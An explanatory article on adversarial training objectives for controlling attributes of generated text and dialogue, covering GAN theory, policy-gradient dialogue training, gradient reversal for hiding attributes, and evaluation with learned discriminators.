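# Adversarial training objectives for controlling the attributes of generated dialogue and text

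## What is an adversarial training objective?

An adversarial training objective is a way of training two machine-learning models against each other. In text generation, the first model is the *generator*, which writes the text, and the second is a classifier. The classifier learns either to tell the generator's sentences from sentences that people wrote, or to detect something the text should not reveal, such as the user's gender. Training alternates between improving the classifier at its task and changing the generator so that the classifier does worse.

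Researchers have used adversarial training objectives to make chatbots sound less mechanical, give them a persona, turn negative reviews into positive ones and reduce gender bias. Each use concerns an *attribute*, meaning any property of a text that people can label or recognise, such as sentiment, formality, persona, gender association or whether the text sounds human. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Nets* and tested it on images. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017) applied it to open-ended dialogue in *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*. They criticised the standard way of training a language model, which this section explains next.

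### What likelihood training leaves to the data

A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text (strictly, to every *token*, which is a word or a piece of one). In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the model is given "so long and thanks for" and assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, a program draws one word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, runs the model again to get new probabilities, and draws the next word.

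*Likelihood training* sets the probabilities. The training program runs through a large body of text, compares the model's prediction at each position with the word that actually follows, and adjusts the model's weights to make that word more probable. The quantity it minimises is the average of

$$-\log p_\theta(\text{next word} \mid \text{context}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, spells out where this leads. If the model could represent any function at all, the lowest possible loss would belong to the one that reproduces the frequencies in its training data:

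$$p(w \mid c) = \frac{\text{number of times } w \text{ follows } c}{\text{number of times } c \text{ occurs}}.$$

Real models only approach this. Izzo compared the Pythia models, an open family with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, against counts from their training corpus. The two agreed almost perfectly on about 20% of contexts in a sample balanced by length and frequency. Agreement generally rose with model size and training compute, but model and corpus still differed greatly on a long tail of contexts.

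The loss has no term for tone, politeness or fairness, so a model picks these up from the word frequencies in its training data. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a model trained on many examples of "The professor said that" followed by "he", which may come to associate professors only with male pronouns. Suppose the next word is "he" 80% of the time and "she" 20% of the time. A model that copies this split has an average loss of 0.50 (using natural logarithms, as in all the figures below), while a model that gives each pronoun an even chance has a loss of 0.69. Likelihood training therefore penalises a model for departing from the skew in its data. Jurafsky and Martin also note that authors from the United States and other developed countries produce a disproportionate share of training text, which skews the output towards their perspectives and topics.

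*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) shows that minimising the loss amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the data and the model, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes the loss as a coverage metric, because a model needs to cover as much of the reference distribution as it can to score well. The loss rises sharply when the model gives almost no probability to a sentence that people do write, but a sentence that the model produces and nobody would write raises the loss only indirectly, by taking probability away from other sentences.

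Li and colleagues blamed likelihood training for the dull, generic, repetitive and short-sighted replies of mid-2010s dialogue systems, such as answering "what's your name" with "I don't know". Earlier work had tried to fix this with hand-written scores for qualities such as informativeness and coherence. Li and colleagues objected that no list of such qualities can cover everything that makes a conversation good. They proposed learning the score from examples of human conversation, which is what a discriminator does.

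### The game between generator and discriminator

A *discriminator* $D$ reads a sample $x$ and returns the probability that $x$ came from the reference data rather than from the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police: competition improves both until nobody can tell the false notes from the real ones. Write $p$ for the reference distribution and $q$ for the generator's. The game is then

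$$\min_G \max_D \; V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[\log(1 - D(x))].$$

The first term is high when the discriminator gives reference text a high probability of being reference text, and the second is high when it gives generated text a low probability of being reference text. Training the discriminator raises $V$, while training the generator lowers it through the second term, the only one the generator can affect.

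Hold the generator fixed and ask what the best discriminator would be. A particular text $x$ contributes

$$p(x)\log D(x) + q(x)\log(1 - D(x))$$

to $V$. Setting the derivative with respect to $D(x)$ to zero gives $p(x)/D(x) = q(x)/(1-D(x))$, and therefore

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x) + q(x)}.$$

This is a maximum because both logarithms curve downwards. An ideal discriminator's output therefore depends only on how often the reference source produces a text relative to the generator, not on whether the text is good.

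For example, people might answer a question with "I don't know" 10% of the time and a specific answer 90% of the time, while the generator does so 60% and 40% of the time. (A perfect likelihood-trained model would already match the human rates, so this gap represents the error of a real one.) The optimal discriminator returns $0.1/(0.1+0.6)$, about 0.14, for "I don't know" and $0.9/(0.9+0.4)$, about 0.69, for the specific answer. The generator can therefore lower $V$ by moving probability from "I don't know" to the specific answer. Once it matches the human rates, the discriminator returns 0.5 for both replies and neither has an advantage.

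The discriminator has to keep changing for this to work. If it is frozen with scores of 0.14 for "I don't know" and 0.69 for the specific reply, the generator does best by dropping "I don't know" altogether, and so uses it less often than people do. A discriminator retrained on that behaviour would give the dull reply 1.0, because now only people say it, and the specific reply $0.9/(0.9+1.0)$, or 0.47. The generator would then gain by saying "I don't know" again. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore alternate between training the two models, with one discriminator update for each generator update in their experiments. They warn that a generator trained for too long without updating the discriminator can end up producing only a narrow set of outputs, a failure now known as *mode collapse*.

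Substituting $D^*$ back into the formula shows what the generator is minimising:

$$V(D^*,G) = -\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p, q).$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of the KL divergences from $p$ and from $q$ to their equal mixture. It is zero only when the distributions are identical. In the example, $V$ starts at −1.09 and falls to its minimum, −1.39, when the model's rates match the human ones.

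Likelihood training and adversarial training have the same ideal endpoint, a generator that reproduces the reference distribution exactly. They differ in how they penalize a generator that falls short. Adversarial training directly penalizes text that the generator produces too often, including "I don't know", whereas likelihood training mainly penalizes the generator for reference text it fails to cover. Because the goal is to match the reference distribution, a discriminator cannot remove a bias that the reference text contains. If people in the reference data write "he" after "The professor said that" 80% of the time, the discriminator outputs 0.5 when the generator does the same, and it would push a more balanced generator back towards the skew.

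These results describe an idealised game. The convergence proof assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and that training can adjust the distribution $q$ directly. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on these methods describes the second assumption as both players being able to update their policies in function space. In practice, training adjusts the weights of neural networks. The survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the game is then nonconvex for the generator and nonconcave for the discriminator, so the usual convergence guarantees do not hold.

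Early in training, generated samples are so poor that the discriminator classifies them as generated with near certainty. The term $\log(1-D)$ is then almost flat, which gives the generator little gradient to learn from. If $D$ gives a generated sample a probability of 0.01, the term changes by only 0.01 per unit of the discriminator's raw score (the number it converts into a probability). Goodfellow and colleagues therefore train the generator to maximise $\log D$ instead, which has a slope of 0.99 at the same point and keeps the same equilibrium.

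Generated text is made of discrete words, so the discriminator's error cannot flow back through it to the generator as it can with images. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by using the discriminator's output as a reward in policy gradient training, which makes high-scoring samples more probable.

### Matching, hiding and showing

Published systems attach a second model to a generator for different purposes, and the terminology does not always distinguish them. A discriminator in the sense above helps make generated text match reference text. It needs samples of both, but no labels for tone or gender. The generator is trained to reduce any difference the discriminator detects, including differences that nobody thought to name.

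An *attribute adversary* is a classifier that predicts a specific label, such as positive or negative sentiment, from a text or from the model's *representation* of it (the vector of numbers in which a network encodes the text). The main model is trained to hide the attribute by making this prediction fail. This requires labelled examples and affects only the attribute that the labels describe.

An *attribute classifier* serves to *show* an attribute. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Controlled Generation of Text*, built a generator that takes a code $c$ for the wanted sentiment or tense, and trained it to minimise

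$$-\log q_D(c \mid \text{generated sentence}),$$

where $q_D$ is the classifier's probability for the requested attribute. If the code asks for a positive sentence and the classifier gives the result a 30% chance of being positive, the loss is 1.20. At 90% it is 0.11. Since each attribute has its own classifier, one labelled dataset for sentiment and a separate one for tense were enough.

Only matching and hiding are adversarial. Hu and colleagues describe their generator and classifiers as "collaborative learners", although they call the classifiers discriminators. The training losses of both the generator and the classifier fall when the classifier recognises the attribute correctly. An attribute adversary can have the same architecture and labels as such a classifier, but the main model's training rewards the adversary's failure instead of its success.

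"Adversarial training" also commonly means training a model on hostile inputs, such as prompts designed to make it misbehave, so that it learns to withstand them. That technique is different because it has no second model that learns to recognise a source or an attribute.

### Two ways to hide an attribute

The usual objective for hiding an attribute comes from *domain adaptation*, where a model learns from one kind of data and has to perform on another. For instance, one might have labelled film reviews and want to classify unlabelled book reviews. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, proposed encoding both kinds so that a classifier could not predict which kind an example came from. The same method hides a social or stylistic attribute when the classifier's categories are "male" and "female" or "formal" and "informal" instead of "film" and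 "book".

Call the part of the network that produces the representation the *encoder*. Let $L_{\text{task}}$ be the loss on the model's proper task, such as reconstructing a sentence, and $L_{\text{adv}}$ the adversary's loss when it predicts the attribute from the representation. The objective is

$$\min_{\text{encoder, task}} \; \max_{\text{adversary}} \; L_{\text{task}} - \lambda L_{\text{adv}}.$$

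Because of the minus sign, the adversary maximises this expression by reducing its own errors, while the encoder minimises it by increasing the adversary's errors and still performing the task well. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the adversary's errors relative to the task.

Suppose an adversary predicts a two-valued attribute with 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. Its average loss is 0.33, compared with 0.69 for an adversary that can only guess. Now suppose a change in the encoder reduces the adversary to guessing but raises the task loss from 0.20 to 0.38. The change lowers the overall objective only if $0.36\lambda$ exceeds 0.18, which requires $\lambda$ to be above about 0.5. With a smaller $\lambda$, the encoder keeps the information because it is useful for the task.

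*Gradient reversal* is the device that lets ordinary training software optimise this objective. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, give the fuller account. They place an extra layer between encoder and adversary. On the forward pass the layer hands the representation on unchanged. On the backward pass, when training works out how each weight should move to reduce the adversary's loss, the layer flips the sign of that signal before it reaches the encoder (in Ganin and Lempitsky's version it multiplies the signal by $-\lambda$). The adversary's own weights receive the normal signal and improve. The encoder's weights move the other way:

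$$\theta_{\text{enc}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{enc}} - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{task}}}{\partial \theta_{\text{enc}}} - \lambda \frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial \theta_{\text{enc}}}\right),$$

with $\mu$ as the learning rate. In a toy test Ganin and colleagues used two interlocking crescents of 150 labelled points each, plus a similar unlabelled set rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network separated the labelled crescents but misclassified some of the rotated points. The network with gradient reversal classified both sets perfectly.

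The method is still used. Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, added a gradient-reversed adversary to a hate-speech classifier to hide which demographic group a post was about. They wanted the classifier's explanations to agree with human ones equally well for every group. They tested values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 and chose 0.5, finding that more adversarial pressure generally narrowed the gap between groups but could modestly reduce classification performance. They note that suppressing group information in the representation does not formally guarantee that the gap will close.

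When an encoder is trained to maximise the adversary's loss, the adversary often converges quickly, and the reversed gradient then nearly vanishes, as Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues (2017) observe in *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation*. A common remedy is to train the encoder to make the adversary predict the wrong label, which gives a stronger signal. But when the representations of both groups are changing, the adversary can respond by flipping its predictions, and training oscillates. This can happen because a high loss does not mean that the attribute has been removed from the representation. An adversary that gives the true label a probability of only 10% has a loss of 2.30, far worse than guessing, yet reversing its answers recovers the attribute most of the time.

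The alternative is to train the encoder to make the adversary *uncertain*. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *Style Transfer in Text*, did this by maximising the entropy of the adversary's prediction,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the adversary gives to label $i$. For a binary attribute the entropy is 0.69 when the prediction is 50/50 and 0.33 when it is 90/10. It is also 0.33 at 10/90, so the encoder gains nothing by making the adversary confidently wrong. John, Bahuleyan and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangled Representation Learning for Non-Parallel Text Style Transfer*, adopted the same objective because it extends easily to many categories, and they needed an adversary that predicts which of thousands of words a sentence contains. Each round of their training begins with the adversary alone, whose gradients do not reach the encoder. The encoder then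 learns to raise the entropy while the adversary's weights stay fixed. Their system also has a cooperating classifier, which keeps sentiment readable in one part of the representation while the adversary drives it out of the other.

Entropy does not fix the vanishing signal, because its gradient also goes to zero as the adversary approaches certainty. A related objective, which Tzeng and colleagues call the domain confusion objective, scores the adversary's prediction against a fixed 50/50 target and keeps a strong gradient even when the adversary is nearly certain. It is less clear how much the choice matters in practice. *Domain Adaptation for Enterprise Email Search* (2019) compared gradient reversal, inverted labels and the uniform target, and found similar performance from all three. All these objectives measure how well the attribute is hidden by how badly the adversary used in training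 predicts it, so a newly trained classifier might still find the attribute.

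## How was a discriminator first used to train a dialogue model?

Li and colleagues built their 2017 dialogue system on a method that Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) had tried on poems and political speeches in *SeqGAN*. The method had to overcome two obstacles. The discriminator's error cannot flow back through discrete words, and a discriminator scores finished texts, while a text generator has to choose one word at a time.

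SeqGAN treats writing as a reinforcement learning problem, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. Each action is the choice of the next word. The reward comes at the end of the text and equals the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the text is real. To estimate the value of a word in the middle, SeqGAN finishes the text several times from that point and averages the discriminator's scores, which is a *Monte Carlo* estimate.

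In one test, Yu and colleagues used a randomly initialised network to generate the "real" data, so they knew its true distribution. They trained generators on 10,000 of the network's sequences and then measured how improbable each generator's output was under that network (lower is better). Likelihood training scored 9.04, a generator rewarded for BLEU (a measure of word overlap with reference text) scored 8.95, and SeqGAN scored 8.74. However, a generator could do well on this measure by repeating a few very probable sequences. In a more direct comparison, seventy experts on Chinese poetry took 60% of the human quatrains for human work, 54% of SeqGAN's and 42% of those from likelihood training, though each group contained only 20 poems.

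### A Turing test as the reward

Unlike SeqGAN's poems, which were generated without any input text, a reply has to fit what the other speaker just said. Li and colleagues therefore gave the dialogue history to both the generator and the discriminator. Their generator is a sequence-to-sequence model in which one recurrent network processes the two preceding utterances and another generates the reply. They first trained it in the usual way on OpenSubtitles, a large collection of film and television subtitles.

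Like the judge in a Turing test, the discriminator has to tell a machine from a person by their conversation. One recurrent network turns each utterance into a vector, a second processes those vectors in order, and a final layer gives the probability $Q_+(x,y)$ that a dialogue with history $x$ and reply $y$ is human. Because this probability depends on both the history and the reply, the discriminator can give a low score to a fluent reply that does not answer the question.

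The generator's objective is the average score of its own replies,

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, Q_+(x,y).$$

Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, the gradient is

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[Q_+(x,y)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

This formula needs the discriminator's score but not its gradient, so it does not matter that words are discrete. (Other systems approximate a gradient through the words instead.) The method is REINFORCE, a policy gradient algorithm from 1992. Li and colleagues estimate the average from a single sampled reply and subtract a *baseline* $b(x)$:

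$$\nabla J(\theta) \approx \big[Q_+(x,y) - b(x)\big] \sum_t \nabla \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1}).$$

The baseline is the reward that a separate network predicts from the dialogue history. Subtracting it from the actual reward makes the gradient estimate from a single sample less noisy without changing its average.

In the earlier example, the generator produces "I don't know" 60% of the time, and the discriminator scores that reply 0.14 and the specific answer 0.69, so the average reward is 0.36. Without a baseline, both rewards are positive, so each update makes whichever reply was sampled more likely, and the preference for the specific answer emerges only over many samples. With a baseline of 0.36, the reward becomes −0.22 for "I don't know" and +0.33 for the specific answer, so every update makes the specific answer more likely and "I don't know" less likely, whichever reply was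 sampled.

### Credit for single words

The formula gives every word in a reply the same reward. Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with the question "what's your name", which a person answers with "I am John" and the machine with "I don't know". The machine's reply gets a low score, so the update makes "I", "don't" and "know" all less likely, even though "I" is a good first word and also begins the human answer. Tuan and Lee (2018), in *Improving Conditional Sequence Generative Adversarial Networks by Stepwise Evaluation*, point out that this happens constantly in conversation. The same opening words are rewarded in one sample and penalized in the next, which makes the training signal erratic.

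Li and colleagues' remedy, *reward for every generation step*, scores each partial reply separately. One of the two ways they tried to get those scores is SeqGAN's Monte Carlo method with five completions per prefix. Suppose that after "I", two of the five completions give a name and score 0.7, while three are evasive and score 0.1. The average is 0.34, close to the baseline, so training barely changes the probability of "I". After "I don't", all five completions might be evasive, and the average drops to 0.1, so training makes "don't" less likely. This method requires a lot of sampling, since a 20-word reply takes 100 completed sequences. One batch of 128 examples needed about a minute on a single graphics processor, and Li and colleagues had to spread the work over eight.

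The faster way is to train the discriminator on unfinished replies as well, so that it can score a prefix directly. But the first word of a reply appears in all of its prefixes, so the discriminator overfits to it. Li and colleagues reduced the problem by drawing only one random prefix from each reply, a method they took from the Go program AlphaGo. Training on prefixes still made the discriminator less accurate, and Monte Carlo gave better results when there was time to run it. Tuan and Lee later changed the discriminator to produce a score after every word and average these to score the whole reply. They report results comparable to Monte Carlo with much less computation.

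### Why human replies had to go back in

In each round of training, Li and colleagues updated the discriminator five times and the generator once. Yu and colleagues had already confirmed for sequence generation that a generator trained too far ahead of its discriminator gets misleading scores.

Even with the five-to-one ratio and a pretrained generator, training on the reward alone broke down within a few hours. The generator's perplexity, a measure of how improbable human text is under the model, rose sharply. Li and colleagues attribute this to the generator receiving rewards only for replies it has sampled itself. If a bad update makes those replies worse, the discriminator recognises nearly all of them as machine-generated and gives them similarly low rewards. The generator can learn from these rewards that its replies are bad, but not what a good reply would look like, and it is very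 unlikely to sample a good one by chance because so many word sequences are possible.

Their fix was to train the generator on the human reply as well, after each adversarial update, with the reward set to 1. They call this *teacher forcing*. With a reward of 1, no baseline and a human reply $y^*$, the REINFORCE update becomes

$$\nabla \log p_\theta(y^* \mid x),$$

which is the ordinary update of likelihood training. Li and colleagues acknowledge this: their final procedure alternates between the adversarial objective and the likelihood objective it was meant to improve on. They also suggest a variant in which the discriminator scores the human reply and the generator learns from it only if the score beats the baseline. *Are You Talking to Me?* (2017), which applied the same recipe to conversations about images, also found it important to keep feeding human replies to the generator.

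So the 2017 results do not show what an adversarial reward can do by itself. They show what it adds to likelihood training.

### Testing the generator with another classifier

A discriminator can also evaluate a finished model, as well as supply the reward for training one. Kannan and Vinyals (2017), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue Models*, tried this on the model behind Smart Reply, which suggests answers to emails in Google's Inbox. They kept the model fixed and trained a discriminator to tell its replies from human ones, which it did correctly 62.5% of the time. The discriminator detected two known weaknesses, the wrong distribution of lengths and too many stock phrases such as "Thank you". But it relied so heavily on length that it favoured long replies even when they were incoherent, and it ranked "Ya" above "Yes" because "Ya" was rarer. Kannan and Vinyals had no evidence that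 people would prefer a model that fooled it more often.

Li and colleagues used the same idea with some safeguards. Their evaluator shared no weights with the discriminator used in training. They trained the evaluator to separate human from machine dialogues and then tested it on new ones. *Adversarial success* is the share of these new dialogues that it misclassifies, so 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

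A useless evaluator also gives a score of 0.5, however good the dialogue model is. Li and colleagues therefore tested evaluators on four tasks with known answers. Accuracy should be 50% when both sets contain human dialogues or both contain machine-generated ones. It should be 100% when one set contains real conversations and the other contains either random utterances or conversations with the true reply replaced by the line that followed it. The average distance from these targets is the *evaluator reliability error*. A classifier that used only which words occurred had an error of 0.232, and the best one, which combined neural and word-based features, had 0.152. Li and colleagues chose a hierarchical network with an error of 0.193 because it could be trained end to end on the text.

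Their other check, *machine-versus-random accuracy*, guards against gibberish. It measures how well a classifier can tell the model's replies from human replies picked at random from other conversations. If the classifier can't tell them apart, the model's replies may be passing as human to the evaluator merely because they are unpredictable.

| System | Adversarial success | Machine-versus-random accuracy |
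|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training, beam search | 0.037 | 0.942 |
| Likelihood training, greedy decoding | 0.049 | 0.945 |
| Mutual information, reranked | 0.073 | 0.953 |
| Mutual information, common replies penalised | 0.090 | 0.880 |
| Likelihood training, plain sampling | 0.372 | 0.679 |
| Adversarial, one reward per reply | 0.080 | 0.945 |
| Adversarial, reward for every step | 0.098 | 0.952 |

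Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next word, while beam search keeps several promising partial replies and returns the best. The mutual-information systems were the established way to avoid dull replies. The reranked version generates many candidates and ranks highest those from which a model can best predict the original message. "I don't know" ranks low because it fits almost any message.

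The adversarial model's success rate was 0.098, double the 0.049 of greedy decoding, but the evaluator still identified its responses as machine-generated about 90% of the time. Plain sampling scored much higher, at 0.372, but its low score on the second check shows that this did not reflect better responses. For example, when asked about "Sammy's response to conditioning", the sampled model produced "objects pick objects up objects objects".

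Decoding accounts for part of the 90%. Greedy decoding always gives the same answer to the same history, so an evaluator could learn to spot it even if the model had learned the frequencies of human replies perfectly. Kannan and Vinyals noticed that sampled replies are harder for discriminators to detect than replies found by search, though people tend to prefer the ones found by search.

The evaluator's reliability error is also about four times as large as the gain of 0.049. The two figures come from different tests, so the error does not cancel the gain, but it makes systems a few hundredths apart hard to rank. Li and colleagues say they expected the adversarial models to do better on this test because the training objective resembles it.

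### What human judges preferred

The human ratings are stronger evidence. Three crowdworkers compared the adversarial model with the mutual-information system on each of 200 items. For single replies, they preferred the adversarial model 62% of the time and the other system 18%, and the rest were ties. For three-turn conversations that each system generated by replying to itself, they preferred the adversarial model 72% to 10%.

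Jiwei Li's dissertation, *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), reports results for an earlier system trained with the hand-written rewards that Li and colleagues wanted to replace. In simulated conversations, that system beat a mutual-information baseline 72% to 12%, almost the same margin as the adversarial model. On single replies, it won only 40% to 36%. If the two experiments are comparable (the earlier conversations ran to five turns), the learned reward's advantage over the hand-written one was in the quality of individual replies.

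It is harder to say how much of the preference came from the discriminator. Li and colleagues also dropped training replies of fewer than five words, gave rare and informative words more weight in training, made beam search favour more varied candidates and penalised words that a reply had already used. They say that dropping short replies "significantly improves" quality and that penalising repeated words "dramatically decreases" repetition. They applied all four techniques to their standard sequence-to-sequence models too, which makes the comparison fairer, but they report no run without them. The judges also did not compare the adversarial model with a plain likelihood-trained one.

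The published samples are uneven. When given "tell me how long have you had this falling sickness?", the likelihood-trained model replied "i'm not a doctor", while the adversarial model with step-by-step rewards replied "A few months, I guess". But the adversarial model answered a remark about a pet snake flushed down the toilet with "i don't think so".

Li and colleagues saw no clear gain when they tried the method on machine translation. They suspected that it helps most when the generator's output is far from the reference text and when many different outputs are acceptable, which is less true of translation than of dialogue.

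### Other groups' results

Independent tests gave weaker results. Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2018), in *Dialogue Generation*, reimplemented the system and trained it on about 157,000 short film dialogues. Crowdworkers rated replies from 0 (unusable) to 2 (good). The adversarial model averaged 0.39, and the same generator with likelihood training averaged 0.40. One of the adversarial model's replies was "can we i . you . you . you". Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke blame sparse and unstable rewards, which can drive the generator towards one reply for every input. When they added an entropy term, which rewards varied word choices, the average rose to 0.53. This suggests that the original reward contained a useful training signal, but that the original method did not exploit it reliably.

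*Posterior-GAN* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reported mixed results. Human judges ranked the adversarial model above likelihood training for both coherence and informativeness on DailyDialog, a small set of clean everyday conversations, but below it for both on OpenSubtitles, the source of Li and colleagues' own training data. The automatic scores improved on both datasets, so someone relying on them alone would have missed the worse result on OpenSubtitles, where the share of distinct words more than doubled and BLEU rose from 0.14 to 0.16.

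The choice of baseline also matters. *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization* (2018) evaluated three adversarial dialogue systems on 600 inputs and found that two did not differ significantly from the mutual-information method, with one exception. The third was more informative but no more relevant. All three differ in design from Li and colleagues' system, so the findings do not refute the 62% to 18% result, but no study in this group reproduced a similar margin. Tuan and Lee also warn that adversarial training can make dialogue less coherent while making it less generic.

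### How far to trust a learned judge

The approach above depends on whether a classifier labels text as human when people would. Bruni and Fernández (2017), in *Adversarial Evaluation for Open-Domain Dialogue Generation*, tested both on the same task. They trained a discriminator on 3.3 million passages from films, subtitles and telephone calls to tell a real next line from a random one. Then they tested it on chatbot replies, with 30 real and 30 generated passages for each of the three sources. The discriminator was right 57% to 70% of the time, while people were right 47% to 52% of the time, no better than chance.

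With so few passages, the 57% could be luck, but the 70% probably is not. The discriminator seems to have picked up patterns that the readers missed. Its verdicts hardly agreed with theirs, and on the telephone data the agreement was worse than chance. A reward from such a discriminator can correct faults that people overlook, but it can also train the model to remove differences that no reader would care about. The readers did not agree much with each other either, perhaps because one or two lines of context are too little to judge by.

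Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models*, reversed the method by using the generator to improve the discriminator. In each round, a generator is trained by policy gradient to produce replies that the current discriminator classifies as human, and the discriminator is then trained on those replies. An early adversarial reply to the question "Why does anything exist?" began "Thou doth not know Jesus his brother". The reply was nonsense, but the discriminator had not been trained on anything like it and classified it as human.

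In ordinary adversarial training, the discriminator trains against the latest generator and loses its ability to detect earlier attacks. To prevent this, Gao and colleagues trained the discriminator on the attacks from all previous rounds and reset the generator to its pretrained state before each new attack. They reset it because a generator that had learned to write gibberish was hard to steer back to fluent text. They also added a classifier that checks whether a reply fits its context, because without it the generator settled on a single strategy that worked in almost any context.

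They then measured how often each discriminator could pick the human reply over a machine's, where guessing gives 50%. Against the worst of the adversarial generators, their discriminator was right 85% of the time, while one trained in the ordinary adversarial way was right 41% of the time. Theirs also did better on GPT-3, a much larger model that it had never seen in training. It scored 86% against the ordinary discriminator's 78% when GPT-3 used greedy decoding, but only 63% against 59% when GPT-3 sampled. Li and colleagues' method takes its reward from the ordinary kind of discriminator, so a generator could go back to a kind of reply that fooled the discriminator earlier and earn a high reward for it again.

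Machine judges have improved a lot since then, but their accuracy still depends on what they have seen. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) took 557 pairs of conversations from a Turing test and asked judges which of the two had a human witness. The people in the original test had been right 54.6% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 reached 77.9% and the commercial detector GPTZero 89.4%. When the AI was told to act like an introverted, nerdy student, Claude's accuracy fell from 96% to 59%, and people mistook the machine for the human more often than not. GPTZero's accuracy held steady on those pairs, but it got only 59% right when the machine was ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that works by simple pattern matching. Claude got all the ELIZA pairs right. *Human or Machine?* (2026) found that people were better than AI at judging speech, with 73% accuracy compared with an average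 of 45% for nine AI judges.

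## What should the discriminator read, and how does its verdict reach the generator?

Li and colleagues gave their discriminator the dialogue history and a reply, and used the single probability it returned as a policy gradient reward. Other systems from 2016 to 2022 differ in what the discriminator reads, what it returns and how that output trains the generator. These choices determine which faults the discriminator can detect and how precisely the generator learns what to change.

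### The reply alone, or the conversation around it

A discriminator that reads only the reply cannot detect whether the reply answers the question. Suppose half of the questions are "what's your name?", which people always answer with "I am John", and half are "how are you?", which they always answer with "I'm fine". A generator that picks one of these answers at random produces each half of the time, just as people do. The optimal discriminator therefore returns 0.5 for both, and the generator gets no signal to correct its replies. If the discriminator also reads the question, it can compare how often people and the generator give each answer to that question. After "what's your name?", it gives "I am John" a score of $1/(1+0.5)$, or 0.67, and "I'm fine" a score of $0/(0+0.5)$, or 0.

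In *Diversity-Promoting GAN*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2018) trained DP-GAN, whose discriminator reads only the reply. In their dialogue test, its replies were no less relevant than those from likelihood training. Annotators gave DP-GAN an average relevance rank of 1.13 (1 is best), compared with 1.19 for likelihood training, though they agreed only weakly on relevance (correlation 0.27). The generator probably learned relevance from the real pairs of messages and replies it also trained on.

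The discriminator can also read a summary of what the text is supposed to convey. *State-Aware Adversarial Training for Utterance-Level Dialogue Generation* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) generates user messages for booking systems from a list of facts, such as "restaurant, food, Chinese". Its discriminator reads the message together with the list, so it can learn to penalise a message that leaves out the type of food. Three experts checked 100 generated messages from each model. With a small recurrent generator, adversarial training raised the share that expressed the facts correctly from 53% to 64%. With T5, a pretrained transformer, the gain was smaller, from 77% to 80%, and word overlap with the human messages hardly changed.

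### Judging a whole dialogue

A restaurant-search assistant can produce sensible replies at every turn and still not find what the user wanted. Liu and Lane (2018), in *Adversarial Learning of Task-Oriented Neural Dialog Models*, therefore had the discriminator judge complete dialogues. Their agent chooses actions such as "confirm the type of food" rather than words. For each turn, the discriminator reads the user's action, the agent's action and a summary of the database results. Its bidirectional recurrent network processes the turns and keeps each feature's highest value across the dialogue. The discriminator uses these values to calculate a probability of success, which the agent receives as its reward at the end of the dialogue.

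Liu and Lane pretrained the discriminator on 500 successful dialogues and 500 random ones, then used it to reward the agent as it practised with a simulated user. After 6,000 practice dialogues, the agent's success rate was 7.4% better than after supervised training alone. A hand-designed reward, with points for each preference the agent identified and each request it handled, produced a 4.2% improvement. But the learned reward made training less stable because the discriminator kept changing. One hundred labelled successes were too few to train a useful discriminator, and 250 brought no clear improvement.

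The discriminator may give a low score to a dialogue that succeeds in a new way, because it learns to separate a collection of successful dialogues from whatever the agent currently does. During training, every new dialogue by the agent counts as a negative example, even if the user gets everything they asked for. To address this, Liu and Lane added dialogues to the collection when users said they were satisfied. Getting such feedback in 10% or 20% of dialogues was enough to raise the success rate further.

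### Reading the generator's hidden states

A likelihood-trained generator has only ever continued human text. When it writes by itself, it continues its own, and small errors can accumulate until the text is unlike anything in the training data. Lamb, Goyal and colleagues (2016), in *Professor Forcing*, trained a discriminator to detect this drift from the generator's *hidden states*, the vectors that a recurrent network updates after each word. The discriminator learns to tell the states that occur when the network is fed human text from those that occur when it writes freely. The generator then minimises

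$$-\log p_\theta(\text{human text}) - \log D(\text{states while writing}),$$

where $D$ is the estimated probability that the states came from human text. Hidden states are continuous, so the discriminator's gradient can reach the network that produced them without passing through a choice of word.

A poor discriminator would mislead the generator, so Lamb and colleagues used the discriminator's gradient only when its accuracy exceeded 75%. They stopped training the discriminator when its accuracy exceeded 99%, because improving it further also hurt the generator.

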